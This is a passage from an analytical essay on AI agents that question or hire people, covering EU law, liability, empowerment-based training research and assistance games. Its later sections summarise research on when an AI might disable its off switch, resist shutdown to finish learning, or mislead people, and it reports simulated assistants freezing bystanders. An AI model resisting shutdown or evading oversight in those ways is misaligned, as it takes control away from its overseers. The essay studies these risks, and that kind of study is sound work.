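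The Act doesn't use the word "agent", as Conventus Law notes. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) cover agents, and under them the provider should ensure that everyone who interacts with the system is informed, whoever its user is. This should protect the nurse and the mother in Bhatt's credit-card example, even though her son uses his agent privately. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

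The law firm Stephenson Harwood lists direct interaction among the guidelines' conditions for the duty to disclose, so the duty might not apply when an AI agent has a clerk put its question to the nurse. Even when it does apply, she need only be told that she is dealing with an AI, so she may not know who runs it or what her answer is for.

Article 14 of the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), applies when an organisation gets personal data about someone from a source other than that person. Here that person is mainly the consultant, because the nurse is telling the agent about the consultant's workload. The hospital must tell him who controls the data, what it will use them for and on what legal basis, what kinds of data it has and where they came from. It must do this within a month at most, or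 when it first contacts him if it uses the data to do so.

Thomas Helbing's *Information to Be Provided Where Personal Data Have Not Been Obtained* lists four exceptions to the duty to inform people, including one for people who already have the information. A hospital might therefore rely on a general notice to staff that describes an AI agent. A consultant could ask for a copy of his data, but he might never think to ask what a nurse told the agent about him.

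Bhatt writes that no law yet covers bystanders whom someone else's agent has silently profiled. That seems too strong when an organisation runs the agent. If a hospital's agent infers from other people's messages that a nurse usually says yes, the hospital holds personal data about her that it got from another source. Article 14 of the GDPR, which covers notice in such cases, makes no exception for agents. Bhatt's claim is more accurate for private users, because the GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities. A son whose agent maps his mother's habits may not have to notify her, although the company behind the agent might.

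His own proposal goes further. Each notice would list the agent's inferences and their sources and explain how to have the inferences corrected or deleted, and people could opt out. But if every agent that reads an inbox sent these notices, people might get hundreds of them and ignore them, much as users approve permission prompts without reading them. The notices would also take up the attention that the other rules are meant to protect.

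An opt-out is easier to justify for some data than for others. The nurse could reasonably insist that the agent ask whoever is on duty instead of whoever tends to say yes. But if she opted out of all questions, her colleagues would have to answer her share. And if the consultant could hide how many patients he has, the hospital might overload him by mistake.

### Oversight from December 2027

The AI Act also requires human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk (Krook, 2026, *The AI Criminal Mastermind*). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for these systems. Duties for AI used in areas such as employment and education now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Duties for AI built into products such as medical devices now start on 2 August 2028.

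An agent that only checks the rota might never count as high-risk. One that allocates work according to how individual staff behave probably would, because the Act lists this as a high-risk use in employment. Even then, whoever the hospital appointed to oversee the agent would have the power to overrule it, and the nurse wouldn't gain that power by answering the agent's questions.

Krook also doubts that a person can supervise agents that make hundreds of decisions in a row. People could review only the critical ones, but it is often unclear which those are. Sending an email is usually routine, unless it gives away a company's secrets. The question to the nurse looks routine too, though it may determine who treats a patient.

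### When the agent hires someone

Suppose the ward is too busy to reply, so the agent uses an app to hire a freelance nurse to go round the hospital and find out which consultants have room. Bhatt wants workers like this nurse to know that an agent is directing them, to have a minimum rate of pay, and to be able to refuse tasks that are unsafe or invade privacy. The nurse might not want to report on a doctor's workload without his knowledge. Her right to refuse would give her little protection if the app then offered her fewer jobs.

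A pay floor also has to cover the right hours. App workers told Human Rights Watch (*EU*, 2026) that they spent 30% to 50% of their working time waiting for orders without pay. If a floor of €16 an hour covers only time spent on tasks, someone who waits for half her day earns €8 an hour. Including waiting time would be fairer but would also make some small errands too expensive to commission.

The main EU law for such workers is the Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It sets no minimum pay and gives no specific right to refuse a task. But if the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law will presume that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. She would then be entitled to any minimum wage her country has.

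Other rights don't depend on her being an employee:

- Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and what the main factors in those decisions are.
- A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.
- Workers can ask for a review of important decisions and must get a written reply within two weeks.
- Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations.
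- Platforms must give workers a private way to contact one another, which would make it easier to refuse a task together.

Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* explains that the directive's broad definition of a platform can include freelance marketplaces based anywhere, if the work takes place in the EU. It is less clear whether the definition includes a market where AI agents do the hiring. The service must involve automated systems that monitor workers or help make decisions about them, but on a site such as RentAHuman, the agent that chooses the worker and checks the result may belong to the client. A worker could argue that the service still involves such a system, while the site's operator could reply that it only introduces people to clients. Courts would have to decide.

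EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). Human Rights Watch reported that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November. A directive generally creates duties for private companies only through national law, so many workers can't yet use these rights against a platform. The European Commission can take late countries to court, where they may face fines.

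### Labels, escrow and screening

Marketplaces could protect workers without waiting for legislators. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend that marketplaces label clients accurately and show whether each listing came through the website, the API or the Model Context Protocol. RentAHuman could easily show the channel, since its server already records it. Workers could then see when software had posted a job, though not who set the goal.

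Escrow does not cover work that a client gets from applicants before accepting them. This happened when one of the two researchers tried a listing. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 recorded no filled places. Mehta and Deshkumar see this as a sign of widespread exploitation, but clients can also close a listing because nobody suitable applied, so the figure is only suggestive.

One proposal would require clients to pay or formally reject applicants before closing a listing. But a formal rejection wouldn't help an applicant who had already done the job, and a client can't pay everyone who applies, since the median listing had 29 applications. It would probably work better to forbid clients to ask applicants for finished work, and to lock the worker's pay in escrow when the client accepts her.

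Mehta and Deshkumar also wrote seven simple rules for screening listings. The rules look for:

- requests to create accounts
- shared passwords
- payment or contact outside the platform
- requests for login codes
- secrecy or impersonation
- many openings at a low price
- mass following on social media

Of the 303 listings, 52 matched at least one rule. The coders had judged 51 of these to be a security concern, and the other was a false alarm. The rule on cheap jobs with many openings matched 35 listings, including the false alarm.

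This result is encouraging for such crude rules, but the test was easy. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after reading and coding the same listings they tested them on, so the result doesn't show how well the rules would work on new listings. They also left obvious test posts and spam out of the count of false alarms. Their breakdown of abuse types adds up to only 35 of the 51 listings, so it is unclear what was wrong with the rest.

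They acknowledge that clients could evade the rules by rewording a request or splitting a large job into smaller ones. A listing that asked someone to ring a ward and find out whether a named consultant was taking patients would probably pass all seven. They therefore also suggest limiting how fast each account can post and having a person check listings above a certain level of risk.

### Who answers for the answer

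Suppose the consultant was already overstretched, and the new patient comes to harm. Bhatt argues that when an agent tries to shift responsibility to someone by asking them to confirm a decision, its developer should stay accountable. He writes that clicking "yes" is not informed consent, and that developers shouldn't be able to use it to avoid responsibility.

Krook examines the criminal law, mainly in the UK, for people whom an AI agent hires. Someone who carries out part of a crime without knowing it is an "innocent agent", and whoever used them is guilty. In an old English case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband, but not the wife, of murder. Similarly, suppose a worker finds out when a consultant goes home and the information is for a stalker. She should not be guilty if she believes that a patient wants an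 appointment. If she suspects the truth and deliberately doesn't ask, a court may treat her as if she knew.

Krook imagines a harder case, in which a user tells an agent to make lots of money and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme with hired helpers. Software can't have criminal intent, the user didn't want a crime, and the developer didn't foresee one. If the helpers didn't know about the scheme either, nobody is criminally liable.

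Krook assesses the liability of four parties in each of five scenarios. Of the 20 outcomes, the party is clearly liable in one, liability depends on facts such as what the party knew in ten, and there is no liability in nine. Those nine overstate the gap in liability, because five of them concern the AI itself, which can't be liable under present law.

Krook's proposals include strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Users and hired workers would be liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers for dangers to society as a whole. This seems harsh on hired workers, who often know least about the plan and can't rely on the label to tell them who is hiring. A duty to take reasonable care, which Krook also discusses, would be fairer. Under that duty, a worker would have to be suspicious if an agent asked her to accept a huge transfer of money, but not if it asked her to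 photograph a bridge.

The nurse's case is more likely to be about compensation than crime. She should answer for whether her report was honest and careful, but she didn't choose the consultant. In England, her employer would normally have to pay for her negligence at work, so her own risk is mostly to her job and her professional registration. The log would matter because it would show whether she was asked for a fact ("Does he have room?") or asked to take responsibility for a decision ("Do you approve this referral?").

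If the developer alone were liable, the hospital would have less reason to set the agent up carefully. A developer that sells the same agent to 100 hospitals doesn't know this hospital's rota, and the hospital let the agent place complex cases without speaking to the consultant. It would be more sensible for the developer to be liable for faults in the design, such as a prompt that hides what a "yes" will trigger, and for the hospital to be liable for how it uses the agent. Neither should be able to pass the loss to the nurse on the grounds that she replied.

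Existing negligence law may not achieve this. As Krook explains, a claimant would have to show that the harm was foreseeable, which is difficult when an agent chooses its own steps. A professional also has a defence if a responsible body of peers accepts the same practice and the practice is logical. If the whole industry uses confirmation prompts to shift responsibility, developers might try to rely on this defence.

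### Taking the question away from the agent

The hospital could also decide that an agent shouldn't handle this kind of referral at all. Bhatt and Sargeant (2024), in *When Should Algorithms Resign?*, call this *algorithmic resignation*, where an organisation decides in advance where to limit AI assistance in favour of people's own judgement. The decision can depend on how uncertain the system is, how experienced its user is, or what the profession's rules require. In a milder version, the system still gives its prediction but warns that it is uncertain and suggests that someone check the prediction.

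Here, the agent might place routine referrals and leave complex ones to a manager, who would ring the consultant. The consultant could say he is exhausted, suggest a colleague, or argue that the hospital should stop accepting such cases until it hires someone. He could therefore influence the goal, which a log, a budget or a notice wouldn't let him do. Resignation is also stronger than the nurse's right to refuse, because if she turns an agent down, it can ask the next nurse.

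But the manager has to make the decision herself. If the agent still picks the consultant and she only clicks "approve", little has changed. Bhatt and Sargeant make a similar point about the GDPR, which restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means. A decision still counts as solely automated if the person involved can't influence the outcome.

Ringing the consultant may also take more staff time than the nurse's one-minute reply. Bhatt and Sargeant expect selective use of AI to save money by preventing costly errors, but they report no trial of it. They also warn that managers' interests may differ from those of their organisation. For example, a manager whose bosses judge her by how fast she places patients may want to bring the agent back.

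Bhatt also worries that a market for human sensing could take the choice away, because platforms send tasks to whoever is available, cheap or compliant. A hospital can withdraw its own agent, but it can't stop an insurer's agent from hiring a stranger to phone the ward.

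## Training systems to widen what people can do

Rules can stop an agent from asking a nurse too many questions, but they don't make giving her more say one of its goals. Some researchers have tried to train assistants to pursue that goal. Most start from *empowerment*, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005 for how much control a person or machine has over what happens next.

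### Choices in bits

A person's empowerment in a given situation is

max I(A; S′)

where A is the action she takes, or a series of actions, and S′ is the state of the world afterwards. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between the two, meaning how much an observer who learned her action would find out about the result. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. "Max" means that the calculation uses whichever mix of actions makes this amount largest, so empowerment measures what she could do, whatever she usually does.

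If every action has a definite result, a person's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results she can bring about. Someone who can reach eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment. If an assistant opens a door to eight more, she has 4 bits. A second door into a room she can already reach doesn't change her empowerment.

A yes-or-no confirmation that decides whether a treatment goes ahead gives the person clicking it 1 bit of control over that decision. If the treatment goes ahead whatever she clicks, she has 0 bits. If the system does the opposite of what she clicked one time in ten, she has about 0.53 bits.

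Suppose Bhatt's clinician used to choose among eight treatments, which gave her 3 bits. The software now asks her only whether the patient has a fever, and treats the patient if she says yes. By the formula she still has 1 bit, because her answer determines whether the patient is treated, but she can use it only by lying. If she is honest, the patient's temperature determines her answer, so an observer who already knew the temperature would learn nothing from it.

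Later researchers use *effective empowerment* to mean the information that people's actions carry, given the current situation, when they behave as they actually do. It is zero for a person who acts as an honest sensor, because all the information she passes on comes from the patient and none from her own view of what should be done.

### Clearing a path without knowing the goal

An assistant usually has to work out what someone wants before it can help. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid this by adding a bonus for the person's empowerment to the assistant's ordinary reward. The bonus favours opening two useful doors over opening only the one the person seems to be heading for.

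They tested this in a small simulated grid, where blocks trapped a person and only the assistant could move them. These are the results of 100 trials with the person in the centre of the grid:

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
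| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The guessing assistants failed when they put a block on the true goal, because the person then waited beside the block and gave no further clues. They did much better when the person started in a corner, succeeding at least 90% of the time. So empowerment was safer when the assistant might be wrong about the goal, but it was slower.

Calculating empowerment takes too long for use with real people, so Du and colleagues used a rough substitute. Their program simulates ten random continuations from each state and measures how much the final positions vary. Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a difficult game about landing a spacecraft, with each of two AI copilots that couldn't see the landing site. They landed successfully in 17% of rounds with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one that also got the empowerment bonus. They rated their control higher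 with the second copilot (4.7 against 3.6 out of 7), but this difference could be due to chance, given the number of survey questions.

The substitute works badly in more complicated settings. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024), it did worse than an assistant that moved at random when the number of blocks rose from two to five or more. The paper's alternative, which needs no list of possible goals, trains a neural network to predict future states in two ways, one that uses the person's current action and one that ignores it. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two predictions, which shows how much the action mattered.

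The new assistant played Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated partner. In a cramped kitchen it scored 91.3, compared with 39.2 for an assistant that inferred the partner's reward and 5.1 for the earlier substitute. But an assistant acting at random scored 69.3, so the other two were weak baselines. The new assistant's lead was smaller in the other two kitchens.

Myers and colleagues also prove a link between empowerment and getting what one wants. If the assistant looks far enough ahead, then

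√E ≤ (β/e) × J

where E is effective empowerment added up over time, J is the person's average reward, e is about 2.718, and β measures how consistently the person picks better actions. Raising E therefore raises the minimum that J can be. The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. Real goals are not, and most of the states a kitchen could be in are ones no cook wants.

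### Writing the obvious part and stopping

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code. A programmer typing a routine line has little empowerment at that moment, because what comes next is easy to predict. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write such parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

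Preparing the training data doesn't require anyone to rate suggestions. A program cuts an existing piece of code at a random point, and a language model estimates how likely each word or symbol of the actual continuation was. Suppose the next four have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 80% and 30%. Multiplying these gives the probability of the continuation up to each point, which falls from 95% to 86%, 68% and then 21%. With a threshold of 50%, the assistant learns to suggest the first three and leave the fourth to the programmer.

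The team tested Empower on 554 programming problems, with a larger language model simulating the programmer. With a small Llama model as the assistant, the pair solved 17.6% of the problems, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative. With a different simulated programmer, the figures were 28.2% and 17.0%. The abstract reports an average gain of 192% over assistants with ordinary fine-tuning, but the largest single gain in the paper's tables is about that size.

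Eighteen people also tried both the trained assistant and an untrained one that made suggestions of limited length, without knowing which they were using. Fourteen preferred the trained assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other, and they were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. This is good evidence that programmers like an assistant that stops at the right point. The study didn't test whether they understood their code better or kept their skills.

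Predictable choices can still be important. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future agents could carry out an action themselves whenever the person would predictably take it. At Claude Code's 97% approval rate, each click on a permission prompt carries at most 0.19 bits of information on average, so an agent following this suggestion might stop asking, even though the prompts exist so that people can refuse the other 3%. The method can also leave people with choices that matter little, such as naming a variable, because the name is hard to predict but usually changes nothing.

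### Protecting a person's last choice

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective for AI systems that deal with many people over a long time. It counts the goals a person could achieve, whether or not she has them now. If V(g) is the chance that she would achieve goal g if she tried, her power in bits is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

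The sum runs over all her possible goals. The exponent can vary, but the experiment uses 2. Squaring gives more weight to results she can reliably bring about. A choice between two certain results gives her 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four different results between them, gives her 0 bits because she can get each result at most half the time. The original formula gives her 1 bit in both cases.

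V depends on what the person knows and how well she chooses, so the system gains from explaining itself. It assumes she expects it to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out, so it has reason to make promises and label its buttons. It also has reason to check before obeying an irreversible command. In one example, where people make errors 10% of the time, it asks twice before obeying.

At each moment, the system tries to minimize the sum of 2^(−W) over all people, where W is a person's power in bits. Someone who falls from 1 bit to 0 adds 0.5 to this sum. Another person who already has at least 1 bit can never lower the sum by that much, however powerful they become. Heitzig and Potham therefore say that the objective discourages the system from taking away a person's last binary choice to benefit someone else.

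This protection is limited because it weighs one person's loss against only one other person's gain. If three others each go from 1 bit to 2, they take 0.75 off the sum, which outweighs the 0.5 added when one person loses their last choice. A system with millions of users could easily find enough small gains to justify that loss. A firm rule against taking away anyone's last choice would be safer than a formula that only penalizes it.

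In the paper's only experiment, a simulated robot had to help a person behind a locked door without knowing where they wanted to go. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. The experiment didn't compare this approach with any other, so the result shows only that the objective can produce this behaviour. More worryingly, the paper's analysis predicts that the system might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate, and might disable its own pause button if it estimated that it was very useful to them.

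### What companies promise and how models score

AI companies have published principles for their models that touch on the same concern. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, but reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not steer users in pursuit of the models' own agenda.

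Developers often use such documents to generate training data, but Sharma and colleagues point out that people's ratings are still central to training. They also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential to disempower the user. Good principles therefore don't guarantee that training will reward a model for following them.

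In 2025, *HumanAgencyBench* tested 25 models on six behaviours, with 500 simulated requests for each. One behaviour was asking clarifying questions. On two others, the models averaged 39.2% for leaving important decisions to the user and 33.5% for encouraging learning. Anthropic's models did best overall and scored 59.5% on important decisions, but they did worst, at 25.1%, on respecting unusual values, such as a user's wish to give up money for a palindrome. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on declining to become a user's partner or personal adviser, while the newer Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%.

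All these models are now old. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, in 48,540 conversations with simulated users, each up to six turns long.

| Area | Helpful behaviour present | Harmful behaviour absent |
|---|---|---|
| All areas | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
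| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |

Learning had the lowest scores in both columns. In one conversation, the model analysed and interpreted the data for a simulated student's psychology paper. In another, a user was choosing between two jobs, and the model began by recommending one. Models also supported independent reasoning less often when the user was a teenager.

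These percentages are a poor guide to how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the simulated users had instructions to provoke them and to keep trying after a refusal. Reviewers thought the pressure was significant or extreme in 71% of the conversations they checked. The scores also depend partly on opinion. A majority of outside experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, but in the *HumanAgencyBench* study individual human raters agreed only weakly with one another. Neither benchmark measures what happens to real people afterwards.

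### More options than anyone wants

Empowerment gives every distinguishable result equal weight. Someone who can choose among 1,024 colours for a hospital's website has 10 bits of empowerment, while a clinician who can approve or reject a treatment has 1. Designers therefore have to decide which results count, which requires some of the judgement about people's goals that the method was supposed to avoid.

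People also have good reasons to give up options. As Myers and colleagues note, a family that has a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, and nobody would want an assistant to discourage them from having one for that reason. A similar problem arose in Lunar Lander when the bonus for empowerment was too large. The copilot overrode the player and hovered instead of landing.

Long menus can also reduce control, because people make mistakes. Suppose someone picks the option she wants 88% of the time when there are two. In a simple model from Heitzig and Potham, she would pick it 60% of the time with six options and 28% with twenty. Their measure of her control is 0.63 bits with two options, 1.09 with six and 0.65 with twenty, so an assistant using it would offer her about six. The original formula always gives a longer menu a higher score, because it doesn't account for her mistakes.

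### One person's power against another's

An assistant can also widen its user's choices by narrowing a bystander's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 400 small simulated grids, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user. The researchers compared the bystander's effective empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random.

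The bystander ended up with less in 27% to 96% of grids, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. Most of these rates are hard to interpret because any decrease counts, so a rate near 50% could mean that the assistant helped bystanders about as often as it harmed them.

The 96% is much clearer evidence of harm. It comes from assistants that pursued the user's inferred goal and could freeze the bystander for three moves. They did so repeatedly, apparently because this kept it out of the user's way. Assistants with the same abilities that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's empowerment in only 27% of grids. Yang and colleagues think this is because these assistants already expected the bystander to move at random, so they had less to gain from stopping it. In other grids, a bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was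 because moving it would not have helped the user.

The team also tried adding the two people's empowerment together. In 52% of 106 grids where the original objective had harmed the bystander, the joint objective left the bystander better off than a random assistant would have. In the rest, it made no significant difference. But the user achieved considerably less. Equal weights are also only one option, and it is unclear how an assistant could apply them to everyone it might affect. In Bhatt's credit-card example, it would need information about what the mother might want to do with her afternoon to work out what a phone call would prevent her from doing.

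### Wanting a task done

People often use an assistant because they don't want to make the choices themselves. Someone who asks an agent to fill in a tax return would be annoyed if it stopped at every box to preserve her influence. *HumanAgencyBench* acknowledges that experienced users may prefer a complete answer based on a guess over a clarifying question. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself, since adults sometimes choose to let others take charge.

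The tax return also shows that whether help widens a person's choices can depend on how far ahead the assistant looks. Over the next hour, doing the form for her reduces her control over what goes into it. Over the day, it gives her a free afternoon, which may offer far more choices than the form did. But over several years, she may forget how to check a return and have to accept whatever the assistant wrote. The evidence on lost skill is too mixed to say how likely this is.

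An assistant can handle some of this by asking a user whether she wants to learn the task or just have it done. It also matters whether she can change her mind later. A ward that lets an agent draw up its rota gives up little if the staff can take the job back next month. But if the hospital has got rid of everyone who knew how to do it, the ward can reject the agent's rota but has nobody who can write another.

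## Systems that must learn from people what to do

Ward staff could never write down everything that makes a rota good. They might forget that two nurses share a car, or not know how much they mind a run of night shifts until they have worked one. In an *assistance game*, a model that allows for this, the machine has the same goal as the person but isn't told at the start what it is, so it has to learn it from what the person says and does.

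### One goal, known to one player

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game between a person and a robot. At each step both of them act, both see what the other did, and both receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for what the person wants. She knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches her. If she makes coffee every morning, it should learn that she wants coffee, without coming to want any itself.

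Because the person and the robot share the reward, she gains by teaching it what she values. In the paper's example, she makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that saw this would probably make 90 more, for a total value of 47.84. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but the robot can infer that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, for a total of 51.

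In an assistance game, the person is still a source of information, but her answers determine what the machine is trying to achieve. When an agent asks a resident how high the river is, it already has its goal, and her answer affects only how it pursues that goal. The person in an assistance game therefore passes the third test for mere use, which the clinician checking for a fever fails.

The person playing the game can refuse to answer, but she still provides information, because everything she does, including staying silent, is evidence about her goal, θ. The game also gives influence only to the person whose goal the machine serves. If an agent plays it with a hospital manager, the nurse it questions has no such influence and is still used as a sensor.

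If the hospital has the agent serve everyone's goals, people may have reason to mislead it. A surgeon who slightly prefers mornings might act as if afternoons were impossible. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) examines one partial remedy, in which the agent learns from choices that require people to give something up, so that misleading it takes a real sacrifice.

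### Whether to leave the off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to a robot that a person may want to stop. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but it is uncertain whether the action it is considering would be good for her. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

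Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1.

- Acting at once yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.
- Waiting for a person who always judges correctly yields 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.
- Waiting for a person who errs one time in five yields 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 6.8.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting for a person who always judges correctly to decide whether to switch it off. It does strictly better if it thinks its planned action could be either good or bad. If she switches it off, it has avoided doing something she didn't want. Waiting helps only because her decision depends on whether the action is good. A robot that regarded being switched off as a random event would have no reason to allow it.

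When the second person errs, she usually stops a good action. In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if she errs less than 2/11 of the time (about 18%), and this limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which waiting still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
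| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Sometimes this is what people would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the robot would also withhold the switch from an adult if it is confident enough, whether or not its confidence is justified.

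The kind of error matters too. In the paper's model of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so someone who wrongly stops the +10 action one time in five would allow the −20 action only about one time in 17. Waiting for her yields 7.08, compared with 7 if the robot acts alone, so the robot should not disable her switch. Waiting for someone who approves everything also yields 7. The robot has no reason to disable her switch, but she doesn't protect anyone. The testers in Anthropic's study who approved most of the dangerous commands were close to this.

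Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants bothers people needlessly or gives up on useful actions, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A company selling assistants therefore has a commercial reason to reduce the assistants' uncertainty. But *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is fallible, a robot without any uncertainty will disable its off switch. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an AI might not value learning at all, or might doubt that it would learn people's actual preferences.

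### When each side knows something different

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a woman wants to delete some files. Her computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only she knows which. Her assistant has code written for one of the two, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

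| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old system | +3 | −5 (her computer crashes) |
| She has the new system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for her decision, she should say yes when she has the new system and no when she has the old one, and their average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking, since the worst outcome is −1, and waits only when it has new code. So an assistant should sometimes act without asking the user, even when it shares her goal and she makes no mistakes.

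If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself, and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues show that adding a channel too narrow to carry everything relevant can make the best assistant defer less. They also prove that an assistant never needs to defer if it observes everything the person observes. Better sensors can therefore remove a reason to defer to people as well as a reason to ask them questions.

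### Misreading what people do

A robot can also learn the wrong goal because it misunderstands how people act. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a person and a robot building a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each will add one more. The person wants shape A, which needs two blocks at the side. The robot thinks she probably wants shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top.

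The robot interprets the person's moves as if she were building alone. If she puts a block at the side, it calculates that someone building shape B would do the same half the time, so the move is only weak evidence that she wants shape A. If the robot initially gave A a 25% probability, it raises that to 40%. B is still more likely, so the robot completes it by putting its own block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot completes B by adding one at the side. Whenever the robot initially gives B a probability above two-thirds, no move gets her shape A.

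The paper's remedy is a robot that treats her moves as deliberate signals. It assumes that someone who wanted B would put her block on top, because a side block might suggest A, so it takes a side block to mean A. This robot is *corrigible*, meaning that people can correct it, whatever it believed at first. But it would misread a person who wanted B and happened to start at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that such a robot is still easier to control because it responds more to what people do. That is plausible for two shapes and two moves, but they haven't tested it with real people.

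### A machine that has finished learning

In the off-switch game, the person's use of the switch is the robot's only source of information about her goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide. In the worked example, the robot might be able to find out for certain whether the action is good by studying the person's old messages, which would reduce the value of the outcome by 0.5. This option would be worth 8.5, more than either acting at once or waiting for someone who errs one time in five.

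*Updated deference*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, develops this into the objection of *fully updated deference*. An AI that is uncertain about its goal defers to people because they know something about the goal that it doesn't. But it can learn this by observing them, and once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it foresees this, it has a reason to resist being shut down now, so that it can finish learning and then act on what it has learned. Making the AI believe that people's behaviour is uninformative wouldn't help, because it would then also learn nothing from their reaching for the off switch.

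None of this would matter if the AI were guaranteed to end up with the right goal. In Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Scott Alexander imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It asks people what the colour is, and once they say red, it has no more use for them.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2016 papers, replied in the post that the paperclip AI is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. He said an AI that started with a broad range of possible goals would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. If observing could itself do harm, for instance because the AI was blocking a railway line, it would ask about that too. If the AI ended up with a goal slightly different from the true one, but people still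 got 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably be far better off than without it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people can now write to end up far from human values. He thinks even a perfect rule would produce an AI that does the right thing, which may not include letting people switch it off.

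Alexander thinks Russell and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human goals that nobody can correct. The block-building robot example suggests that Russell's condition isn't enough. The robot assigned the true goal a 25% probability, but the person still couldn't correct it in time because its model of how her goal affected her behaviour was wrong. It might have learned with more moves, which supports Russell, but learning later doesn't help if an early mistake is irreversible. Yudkowsky's claim that every known rule would end in disaster is much stronger, and he doesn't prove it in this exchange.

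### Attempts with current models

Researchers have found several natural places for this kind of uncertainty in modern AI training since 2022, when Alexander also wrote that there were none.

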